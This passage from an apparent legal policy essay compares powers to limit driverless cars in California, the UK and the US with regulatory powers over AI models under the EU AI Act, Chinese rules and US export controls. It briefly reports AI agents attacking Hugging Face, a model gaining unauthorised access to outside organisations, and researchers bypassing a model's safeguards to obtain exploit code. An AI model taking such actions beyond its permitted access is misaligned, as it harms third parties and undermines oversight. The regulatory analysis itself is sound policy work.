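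Some limits apply to a whole class of vehicle. Driverless heavy trucks that carry freight may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between depots and similar sites. The DMV first proposed requiring truck makers to file a list of every route and local road they would use. It dropped the idea when companies objected that they could not keep the list up to date as they grew.

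### The second permit for passenger services

A company that wants to carry the public in driverless cars also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers such as limousine services and decides whether they may carry passengers and charge them. The Commission has separate programmes for pilots and for full deployment, each with and without a driver. A company must first hold the matching DMV permit, which allows the vehicle on the road.

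The DMV and the Commission can set different limits on the same company. In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the Commission to set safety requirements before any expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Within days of the Commission's decision, the DMV imposed a stricter limit, which applied because a company needs permits from both agencies.

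### Cruise's fleet limit of August 2023

Late on 17 August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and the robotaxi's passenger was injured. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until it had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken corrective action. Cruise accepted a maximum of 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 by night, which implies it had been running about 100 and 300.

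News reports disagreed about whether the DMV ordered the cut or requested it. Hull (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, wrote that officials had ordered it. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*, the DMV used the word "requested", and in a later statement carried by KQED it said that Cruise "has agreed to a 50% reduction". The DMV's wording is more reliable because the agency knew what it had done. Cruise agreed to the limit but did not negotiate as an equal, since Mission Local reported that the DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the company's permits.

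In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for proposed new rules, the California DMV wrote that its enforcement authority provided for "only a complete cessation of operation on public roads". That passage concerns testing permits, but the DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) also describes measures short of a full suspension as an addition to its powers. In August 2023 the DMV could apparently order all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road but could not order the company to halve its fleet, so it may have had to ask. No rule on fleet size would have prohibited Cruise from breaking its agreement by sending out 60 cars one afternoon.

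The statute probably gave the DMV enough authority to write a rule for cutting one company's fleet after granting a permit, but the DMV had not written one. Section 38750 already allowed it to make regulations on "the aggregate number of deployments of autonomous vehicles on public roads". The nuclear regulator, by contrast, had both the statutory authority and a procedure when it made Maine Yankee's promise binding.

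The agreed limit lasted until the DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars altogether. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing with immediate effect. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds:

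- The vehicles' performance showed that they were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- An act or omission by the company or its agents made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Cruise was testing in a way that required immediate suspension for the safety of people on the road.

The misrepresentation charge concerned what Cruise told the DMV about the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it that part of the video, and Cruise replied that it had shown the full recording.

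Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet more than six weeks before the October crash. Halving the number of cars should roughly halve the number of collisions, but it did not change how each car drove. A cap on the number of AI agents would likewise make failures less frequent without making any single failure less serious, so it suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare, catastrophic ones.

The DMV withdrew two of Cruise's three permits but left in place the one for testing with a safety driver. This in effect imposed an operating limit, since the same cars could still drive themselves with a person ready to take over. Separate permits can give a regulator a rough way to lower a limit even where it can only suspend permits.

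### California's restrictions short of suspension

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, two years and eight months after its request to Cruise. It announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow in stages. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026. The section on restricting deployment permits specifies no later starting date.

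That section lets the DMV impose "operational restrictions" when a problem does not require full suspension or revocation. It may:

- cut the daily fleet in an area that it chooses
- shrink the operational design domain by area, type of road, weather or similar conditions
- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle.

Speed is not on the list, but the DMV's announcement includes speed limits among the new restrictions. The list is expressly open-ended, so the DMV has a good argument that the list covers speed limits.

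Some of these restrictions have a less explicit legal basis than others. The 2019 version of section 38750 mentioned the number of vehicles but not their hours, roads or weather, so restrictions on those would have to count as "additional requirements" necessary for safe operation. An early draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) would have removed the doubt. According to a California Assembly analysis, the draft listed restrictions on area, hours, type of road, speed and weather, and required the DMV to send the manufacturer its reasons and evidence. In its final rule, the DMV relied on section 38750, which the bill amended, and on its general rule-making power.

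The DMV must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit. The grounds for a restriction include a breach of the rules, misleading information and good cause to find an unreasonable risk of death or injury. If the manufacturer asks for a hearing within ten days, the DMV must either hold it before the restriction takes effect or postpone the restriction until it has decided. If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can restrict the permit at once. The manufacturer then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must follow within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or a department officer appointed by the director, conducts both kinds of hearing.

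The rule does not specify how the DMV should decide how far to cut a fleet. A hearing covers only the listed grounds for action, so a manufacturer can dispute whether its cars pose an unreasonable risk but has no obvious way to argue that 75 cars would be as safe as 50. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data on how it has corrected the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied.

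After any "suspension, revocation, or restriction", the manufacturer must stop deploying "affected autonomous vehicles" until the DMV has verified its account of the repairs. If a court read "affected" to mean every car of the same design, an order limiting deployment to half the fleet would stop the whole fleet. The sensible reading is that the clause applies only to the vehicles or features that the restriction excludes, because otherwise the restriction power the DMV added would be no different from suspension. A statute for AI models should state explicitly that the permitted part of the service may continue.

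Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could order the limit that it negotiated with Cruise, but it might still prefer to ask. A collision under investigation is not necessarily an imminent hazard, and unless the DMV found one, it would have to wait 30 days for a limit that Cruise accepted in one day. An order is more useful when the company refuses or when the regulator wants a breach to carry a penalty.

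The rules also allow a much faster and narrower limit. Since July 2026, local emergency officials have been able to send an electronic message that bars driverless cars from an area, such as the one around a fire. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The officials do not have to show that anything is wrong with the cars or consult the agency that licensed them.

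### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains similar powers. It lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle for automated use if the vehicle passes the "self-driving test". To pass, it must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

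The act requires the Secretary of State to publish a statement of safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall. The legislature has set a harm threshold, though it is general and not numerical. In California, the DMV's test is whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, and its rule does not compare the vehicle with a human driver.

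An authorisation applies to particular features of the vehicle and to the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can use them. If a car passed the test on motorways but failed it in towns, the authorisation would cover only motorways. The Secretary of State can attach conditions and can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, for example if the vehicle no longer meets the test. The power to vary matters most for an operating limit, and the statute grants it expressly, so the government would not have to infer it from the powers to suspend and withdraw.

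Each authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine this company or order it to correct a fault. A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, comparable to the California Commission's, lets the authorities specify where a service may operate and attach conditions. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives a city more say than San Francisco had.

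Most of this scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilots of commercial services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to implement the full act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, ministers have not yet used the power to vary a full authorisation, and it is unclear whether they will use it as readily as the DMV made its request to Cruise.

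### Exemptions from US safety standards

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal government does not license the designs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect. NHTSA has more control over a vehicle that cannot meet a standard, such as a driverless van with no mirrors, because its maker needs an exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30113. NHTSA may grant the exemption temporarily "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate".

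Congress also wrote numerical limits into the statute. An exemption for a new safety feature, or for a vehicle at least as safe overall as those that comply, lasts up to two years and can be renewed. The manufacturer must support its application with evidence, the public may comment, and NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest. The exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the country in any 12 months, even if the evidence would justify more.

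In February 2020 NHTSA granted such an exemption to Nuro for the R2, a small electric delivery vehicle with no room for people and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Nuro did not have to fit mirrors, a standard windscreen or a reversing camera that met the federal rule. It could make up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, the statutory maximum. In return, it had to keep ownership and control of the vehicles and report regularly on their performance throughout their working lives.

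The exemption covered equipment such as mirrors and windscreens, but NHTSA used its terms to supervise the software that drove the vehicle, which the wording of the statute appears to allow. NHTSA has this power only when a company needs an exemption. A company that adds similar software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and mirrors doesn't need one, so NHTSA has no exemption to attach terms to, even if the software is worse. A licensing law for AI would have the same flaw if it required permission for some feature only loosely related to the danger.

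### What makes these limits workable

Limits on automated vehicles work partly because the vehicles use public roads, where the state already decides who may drive and other people can see the harm. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. By contrast, misuse of an AI model usually happens on private computers, so the developer may be the only party with a record of it, and the victim may not know that a model was involved.

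A fleet is also easy to count. Each car has a number plate, it can be in only one place at a time, and the DMV collects quarterly mileage for each vehicle in commercial fleets. Only the developer can directly count the agents running on its servers, so a regulator would need access to the developer's records to enforce a cap of 50 agents.

A car's speed is easy to measure with a radar gun, and the link between speed and injury is well understood. No single measurement of a general-purpose model is both as easy to make and as clearly linked to harm, so a cap has to rely on proxies.

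The largest difference is in the declared domain. A car maker can list the streets its vehicle will use, test it on a fair sample of them and program it to stop at the boundary. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in this way, because users decide what to ask. OpenAI could declare that ordinary customers may not use Astra to write exploits, but it could not certify that the model is incapable of writing them, since the default version still completes a small share of such requests in testing. A maximum failure rate would have to replace California's certificate of incapacity. The 50,000 miles of testing throughout the domain would also have no equivalent, because nobody knows what a fair sample of all possible requests would be.

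Robotaxis and AI models are most alike in being centrally controlled. A robotaxi company can direct its whole fleet out of an area in two minutes, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change what every customer gets about as quickly. An AI regulator could copy the emergency message directly. If agents began to attack a hospital network, an official could tell developers to keep their agents away from the network's addresses for a set time. The order would not depend on any measurement of capability, and the network's operator could check its own logs to see whether the agents had stopped.

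California extends this control to cars that customers own. A manufacturer may not let the automated driving system in a privately owned car operate on public roads until the car has the latest validated safety and map updates. The manufacturer can enforce that rule because it still controls the software after the sale. A developer cannot enforce such a rule on a model whose weights it has released for download, so a limit on that model would have to apply to the people who run the copies.

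## Powers to restrict AI models in the European Union and China

A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, but not to sell a general-purpose AI model in the European Union (EU). Instead, the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a regulator powers over the model once it is on the market. The Act treats models, such as GPT-6 Astra, separately from the systems that run on them, such as ChatGPT. Under *Article 88, EU AI Act*, only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

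### From the provider's tests to a Commission measure

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, part of an unofficial online edition of the Act, reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to the most capable models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health and public security, and be able to spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can designate other models, using criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

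Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the results. Astra's system card is the kind of evidence these duties produce, and the Commission uses such evidence as the starting point for its later steps.

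*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the provider's records under Article 55 and any other information needed to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office can also test a model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, it can do this either because documents don't give it enough information to judge whether the provider complies, or because it wants to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An investigation of systemic risk does not require a suspected breach,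 so a provider that complies fully with Article 55 may still have to give the Commission access to its model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to request access to source code, model weights and the servers that host the model. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which would presumably include versions with the safeguards switched off. It can also make the provider disable logs that would show which tests the evaluators ran. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI a say over publication. Experts under Article 92 instead work for the Commission, which must consider their business ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

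The last step is a request for measures. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows three kinds "where necessary and appropriate":

- Compliance: the provider takes measures to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative.
- Mitigation: the provider reduces a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU.
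- Market access: the provider restricts the making available of the model on the market, withdraws it or recalls it.

The compliance clause does not cover Article 55, so if OpenAI tested Astra badly, the Commission could fine it for the breach but could not use that clause to order better tests. The market-access clause adds no condition beyond necessity. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore needs an evaluation before it requests a new safeguard but not before it requests a withdrawal.

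Article 93 also allows a negotiated result. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. For example, OpenAI could offer to keep exploit-writing within Daybreak Blue, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. The US nuclear regulator similarly made Maine Yankee's promise to run at lower power binding. The Commission may reopen fining proceedings it has closed if the provider breaks a binding commitment or the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

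### Procedural rights, fines and interim measures

Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checking of products on sale. A recital reproduced on Springlex describes these rights as a safeguard where the Act's own procedural rights are insufficient. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In urgent cases, the authority may act at once and hear the company afterwards.

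A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, for withholding information or access to a model, or for failing to carry out a requested measure. Article 101 does not separately list the breach of a binding commitment, so the Commission would have to penalize that breach under one of the listed grounds.

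Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The regulation also lets the provider see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

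A fine does not take a model off the market, and Article 93 uses the word "request" rather than "order". Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, however, lets the Commission order interim measures by decision in urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, including a bar on making the model available. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act.

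This power may not survive a court challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The Commission based its regulation on two provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. A provider could argue that a power to ban a model temporarily is too important to count as a detail of either, and that only the EU's legislature could create it. The Commission could reply that the Act already allows it to restrict or withdraw models, and that Article 18 of the 2019 regulation accepts urgent action before a hearing. That would justify delaying a hearing, but not turning a power to request measures into a power to order them. Even if the interim power is valid, it requires an apparent breach, so the Commission could not use it against a provider that had complied with the Act and still released a dangerous model.

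### Whether "restrict" covers a partial limit

Suppose the Commission wanted OpenAI to keep selling Astra in the EU but to block exploit-writing for everyone except vetted defenders. The market-access clause would support this if "restrict" covers limiting one class of use. If the word refers only to access to the market as a whole, the Commission would need another legal basis.

The wording gives the Commission a good case for limiting a model without removing it. Withdrawal and recall already remove a model completely, so "restrict" should mean something less. Elsewhere, the Act uses "prohibit" for a complete bar. *Article 79* refers to measures to "prohibit or restrict" an AI system, and *Article 83, EU AI Act* uses the same two verbs. The definition of "making available on the market" also supports this reading, because it covers supply "for distribution or use". OpenAI supplies Astra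 as a continuing service, and a company can restrict such a service by customer or purpose.

OpenAI would answer that the clause restricts supply, while a rule about exploit requests governs how customers use a model they already have. "Restrict" could still have its own meaning under this reading, since it might allow the Commission to stop new sales while existing customers kept their access, or to limit sales to businesses.

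The structure of Article 93 gives OpenAI a better argument. Blocking a dangerous type of request is clearly mitigation, and the Act allows the Commission to request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. If the Commission could request the same block as a "restriction", it could avoid that condition whenever it liked. EU lawmakers rejected a similar shortcut in 2026, when they amended the Act and gave the AI Office more power over AI systems. According to a recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office may not avoid the limits on a specific power by relying on a related general one. The recital concerns AI systems, but its reasoning also applies to models.

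But under this argument, the Commission could ask for Astra's complete withdrawal without an evaluation, yet would need one to block a single use, which is an awkward result. Chief Judge Srinivasan objected to the same kind of result in the US shock-device case. An EU court could avoid the problem by requiring strong evidence for every serious measure, since the opening of Article 93 requires each to be necessary and appropriate.

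The general EU law principle of proportionality also favours partial limits. The Court of Justice held in *Fedesa* (1990) that an authority must choose the least onerous measure when several appropriate ones are available. If blocking exploit requests would deal with the risk, the Commission could not lawfully insist on withdrawal. American courts apply no equally general rule, and the drug statute in the methadone case did not contain a word like "restrict".

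But proportionality limits how an EU institution uses its powers and cannot give it new ones. If "restrict" covers only access to the whole market, the Commission cannot read the word more broadly because a smaller measure would burden OpenAI less. OpenAI could also invoke proportionality against a partial limit. Astra's default safeguards already block most exploit requests, so OpenAI could ask how much more protection an order would bring and what defenders would lose.

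The EU courts have not decided what "restrict" covers. The Commission's case is strongest for limiting which classes of customer can get the model, because that directly restricts supply. It is weaker for banning one type of request, and weakest for capping running time or computing power, which affects only how the model works after a customer has access. A careful Commission would evaluate the model first and request the limit as mitigation, because the meaning of "restrict" would then matter much less.

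### What the Code of Practice adds

In July 2025, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the Act's rules on models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to meet its duties.

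The safety chapter supplies much of what Article 55 lacks. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its model can do, explain which risks it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, holding the model back or restricting its availability. The chapter lists usage restrictions as one way to restrict availability. This supports the broader reading of Article 93, but only weakly, because a voluntary code cannot settle the meaning of a statute. The chapter also suggests opening a model to vetted users first and widening access in stages, much as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue.

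The provider still sets its own tiers, so the Code does not supply a public harm threshold, but it does give the Commission something to enforce. If a company wrote that a certain cyber capability was acceptable only for vetted users and then sold it to everyone, the Commission could use the company's document as evidence that it had failed to reduce a systemic risk. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

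### High-risk systems that comply but still present a risk

Other powers apply to AI systems, especially those the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. These include systems that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or rank emergency calls, and safety components of certain regulated products. For many of these uses, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, so the authorities rely on an evaluation run by the developer.

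Article 79 deals mainly with systems that break the rules. A national market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority must provisionally prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another authority objects within a set period, normally three months.

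*Article 82* of the EU AI Act applies when a national authority has evaluated a high-risk system and found that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove that risk. The operator must correct every copy of the system it has supplied in the EU. The European Commission reviews the national measure, decides whether it is justified and can propose a different one.

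Suppose the provider of a system that ranks emergency calls has tested it, declared its accuracy and met every requirement, but doctors later find that it ranks some heart attacks too low. The authority could accept that the declaration was correct when the provider signed it and still require the provider to remove the danger. The provider might retrain the system or prevent it from ranking calls about chest pain until a nurse has reviewed them. The second option would be an operating limit below the system's certified capability.

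Article 82 of the EU AI Act comes closer than any other provision of the Act to allowing a cap below certified capability, because it lets authorities further limit a system that already complies. At Maine Yankee, the NRC relied on the owner's failure to meet an existing requirement. An authority acting under Article 82 needs no such failure, so it could respond to a new method of misuse that appears after a provider has passed every test.

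Article 82 has gaps. It requires a result but lists no particular limits, so a provider could argue that it may choose any method that removes the risk. It does not repeat Article 79's power to restrict the system if the operator does nothing. It also covers only high-risk systems. Astra's ability to write exploits does not make every product built on it high-risk, because that classification depends mainly on intended use. For models, the nearest equivalent is mitigation under Article 93, which also requires no breach but does require an evaluation by the AI Office.

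Authorities cannot make full use of Article 82 until the rules for high-risk systems apply. The 2026 amending law postponed these rules for most systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the duties attached to it. Article 82 is in a different chapter, but authorities cannot find that a system complies with the high-risk requirements until those sections apply.

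The same law made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and the law's recitals specifically mention the measures in Article 16(3) of the 2019 market surveillance regulation. One of those measures is to set conditions that a company must meet before it makes a product available, which is close to a licence condition even though the product needs no licence.

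The AI Office would still need grounds to act. A recital of the AI Act limits the procedure for risky systems to those that are high-risk, that involve a prohibited practice, or that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. A coding agent that discloses that it is AI and has no high-risk use probably falls outside all three categories, even if it is very good at breaking into computers.

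### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

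Mondaq describes two sets of requests for information from the AI Office. One covered security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information", but Article 101 allows fines if a provider of a general-purpose model fails to comply.

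In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office was asking about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. They concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

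According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during tests, and the scope provision, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to providers that place models on the EU market. A company could argue that a model still being tested internally is not on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. That answer is stronger for a model already on sale in the EU than for one that has never been released outside the company.

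The Commission also has no authority yet over some older models. The European Commission (2025) states that the AI Act will start applying on 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

None of these accounts reports that the AI Office has started its own evaluation under Article 92 or requested a restriction under Article 93. The two requests about agents may lead to an evaluation, since insufficient information is one of the grounds for one.

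### China's filing and security assessment

China checks public AI services before they reach most users. Its main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company or research institute uses only internally. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements cover most public chatbots.

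The provider runs the assessment. A technical document of February 2024 from China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260-003, gives the pass marks. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document the provider:

- inspects at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must be acceptable
- builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, with at least 90% of the answers acceptable
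- checks that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse
- checks that it refuses no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer.

The last two figures limit both kinds of error a safeguard can make, so a developer could not pass simply by making its model refuse everything. Anthropic published only one of the two rates for its newest Fable 5 classifier.

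These tests measure a service's answers and provide little evidence of the most its model could do. Many of the 31 risks concern content, including discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and material that threatens state power or national unity. A model with a strong hidden ability to write exploits could pass if it answered the sampled questions acceptably. The pass marks therefore resemble a cap on a classifier's error rate more than a limit based on measured capability.

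Chinese authorities can investigate beyond the provider's own results. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data and how its algorithm works. It must also give the inspectors the technical help and data they need. Inspectors therefore have a broad legal right to information, but unlike the EU's implementing regulation, the measures do not list model weights or access to a model without its safeguards.

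The written rules do not expressly allow the CAC to accept a filing subject to an operating limit. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern the filing procedure, require the authorities to register a complete file within 30 working days and to reject an incomplete one with reasons. They also allow a provider to file up to ten working days after its service starts. For generative AI, however, the authorities have treated a completed filing as a condition of public launch. Officials can therefore withhold acceptance until the provider adds a filter or removes a function, although the rules do not describe this leverage. This may limit the system in practice, but a provider would find it hard to identify the legal power behind the limit or to contest its extent.

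Other provisions can restrict a service after launch. Article 10 requires the provider to state publicly which users, situations and purposes the service is for, much as a car maker declares an operational design domain. Article 14 requires the provider to act against users who break the law with the service by warning them, restricting functions or ending their access. Under Article 21, where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can order the provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Such an order could require the provider to narrow the service, but only in response to a violation. The Interim Measures have no equivalent of the EU's Article 82 for a service that has passed every test and remains dangerous.

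## Export controls and informal requests in place of a licence

Unlike China, where providers need official acceptance before launching a new chatbot, the US has no such requirement for frontier models. In June 2026, US officials used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a specific company that it now needs an export licence for a stated item or transaction. That month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and OpenAI did so.

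### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. It made Fable 5 available to the public and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview before the release.

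At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. That term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore applied to a programmer in Toronto, a Japanese student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to an American customer in Ohio.

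The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer reports. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. With a working check, American customers would have kept full access under the same letter. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Semafor's *US releases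 powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention it.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned to service first. That makes sense if the limit is on users, because a hospital's security team needs fewer safeguards than an anonymous customer. In practice, the annex worked as a list of approved customers, even though the June order had never prohibited Anthropic from serving US citizens at American companies.

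The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic, working closely with the government, had added its new classifier, which blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. If the bypass succeeds, Anthropic expects any answer to lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also promised to tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside substantial computing power for government testing and research.

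Commerce removed the licence requirement instead of granting a licence with conditions, so no published order obliges Anthropic to keep the classifier. Anthropic plans to refine the classifier to block fewer legitimate requests, and nothing in the published record requires the company to ask Commerce first.

### Two accounts of the risk

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

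The government considered this grave. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. There may have been a second concern. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, also lists fears about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. That part of the story rested on a single source, and Anthropic says that the government never raised it, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*

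Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreign spies did little to limit what they could do.

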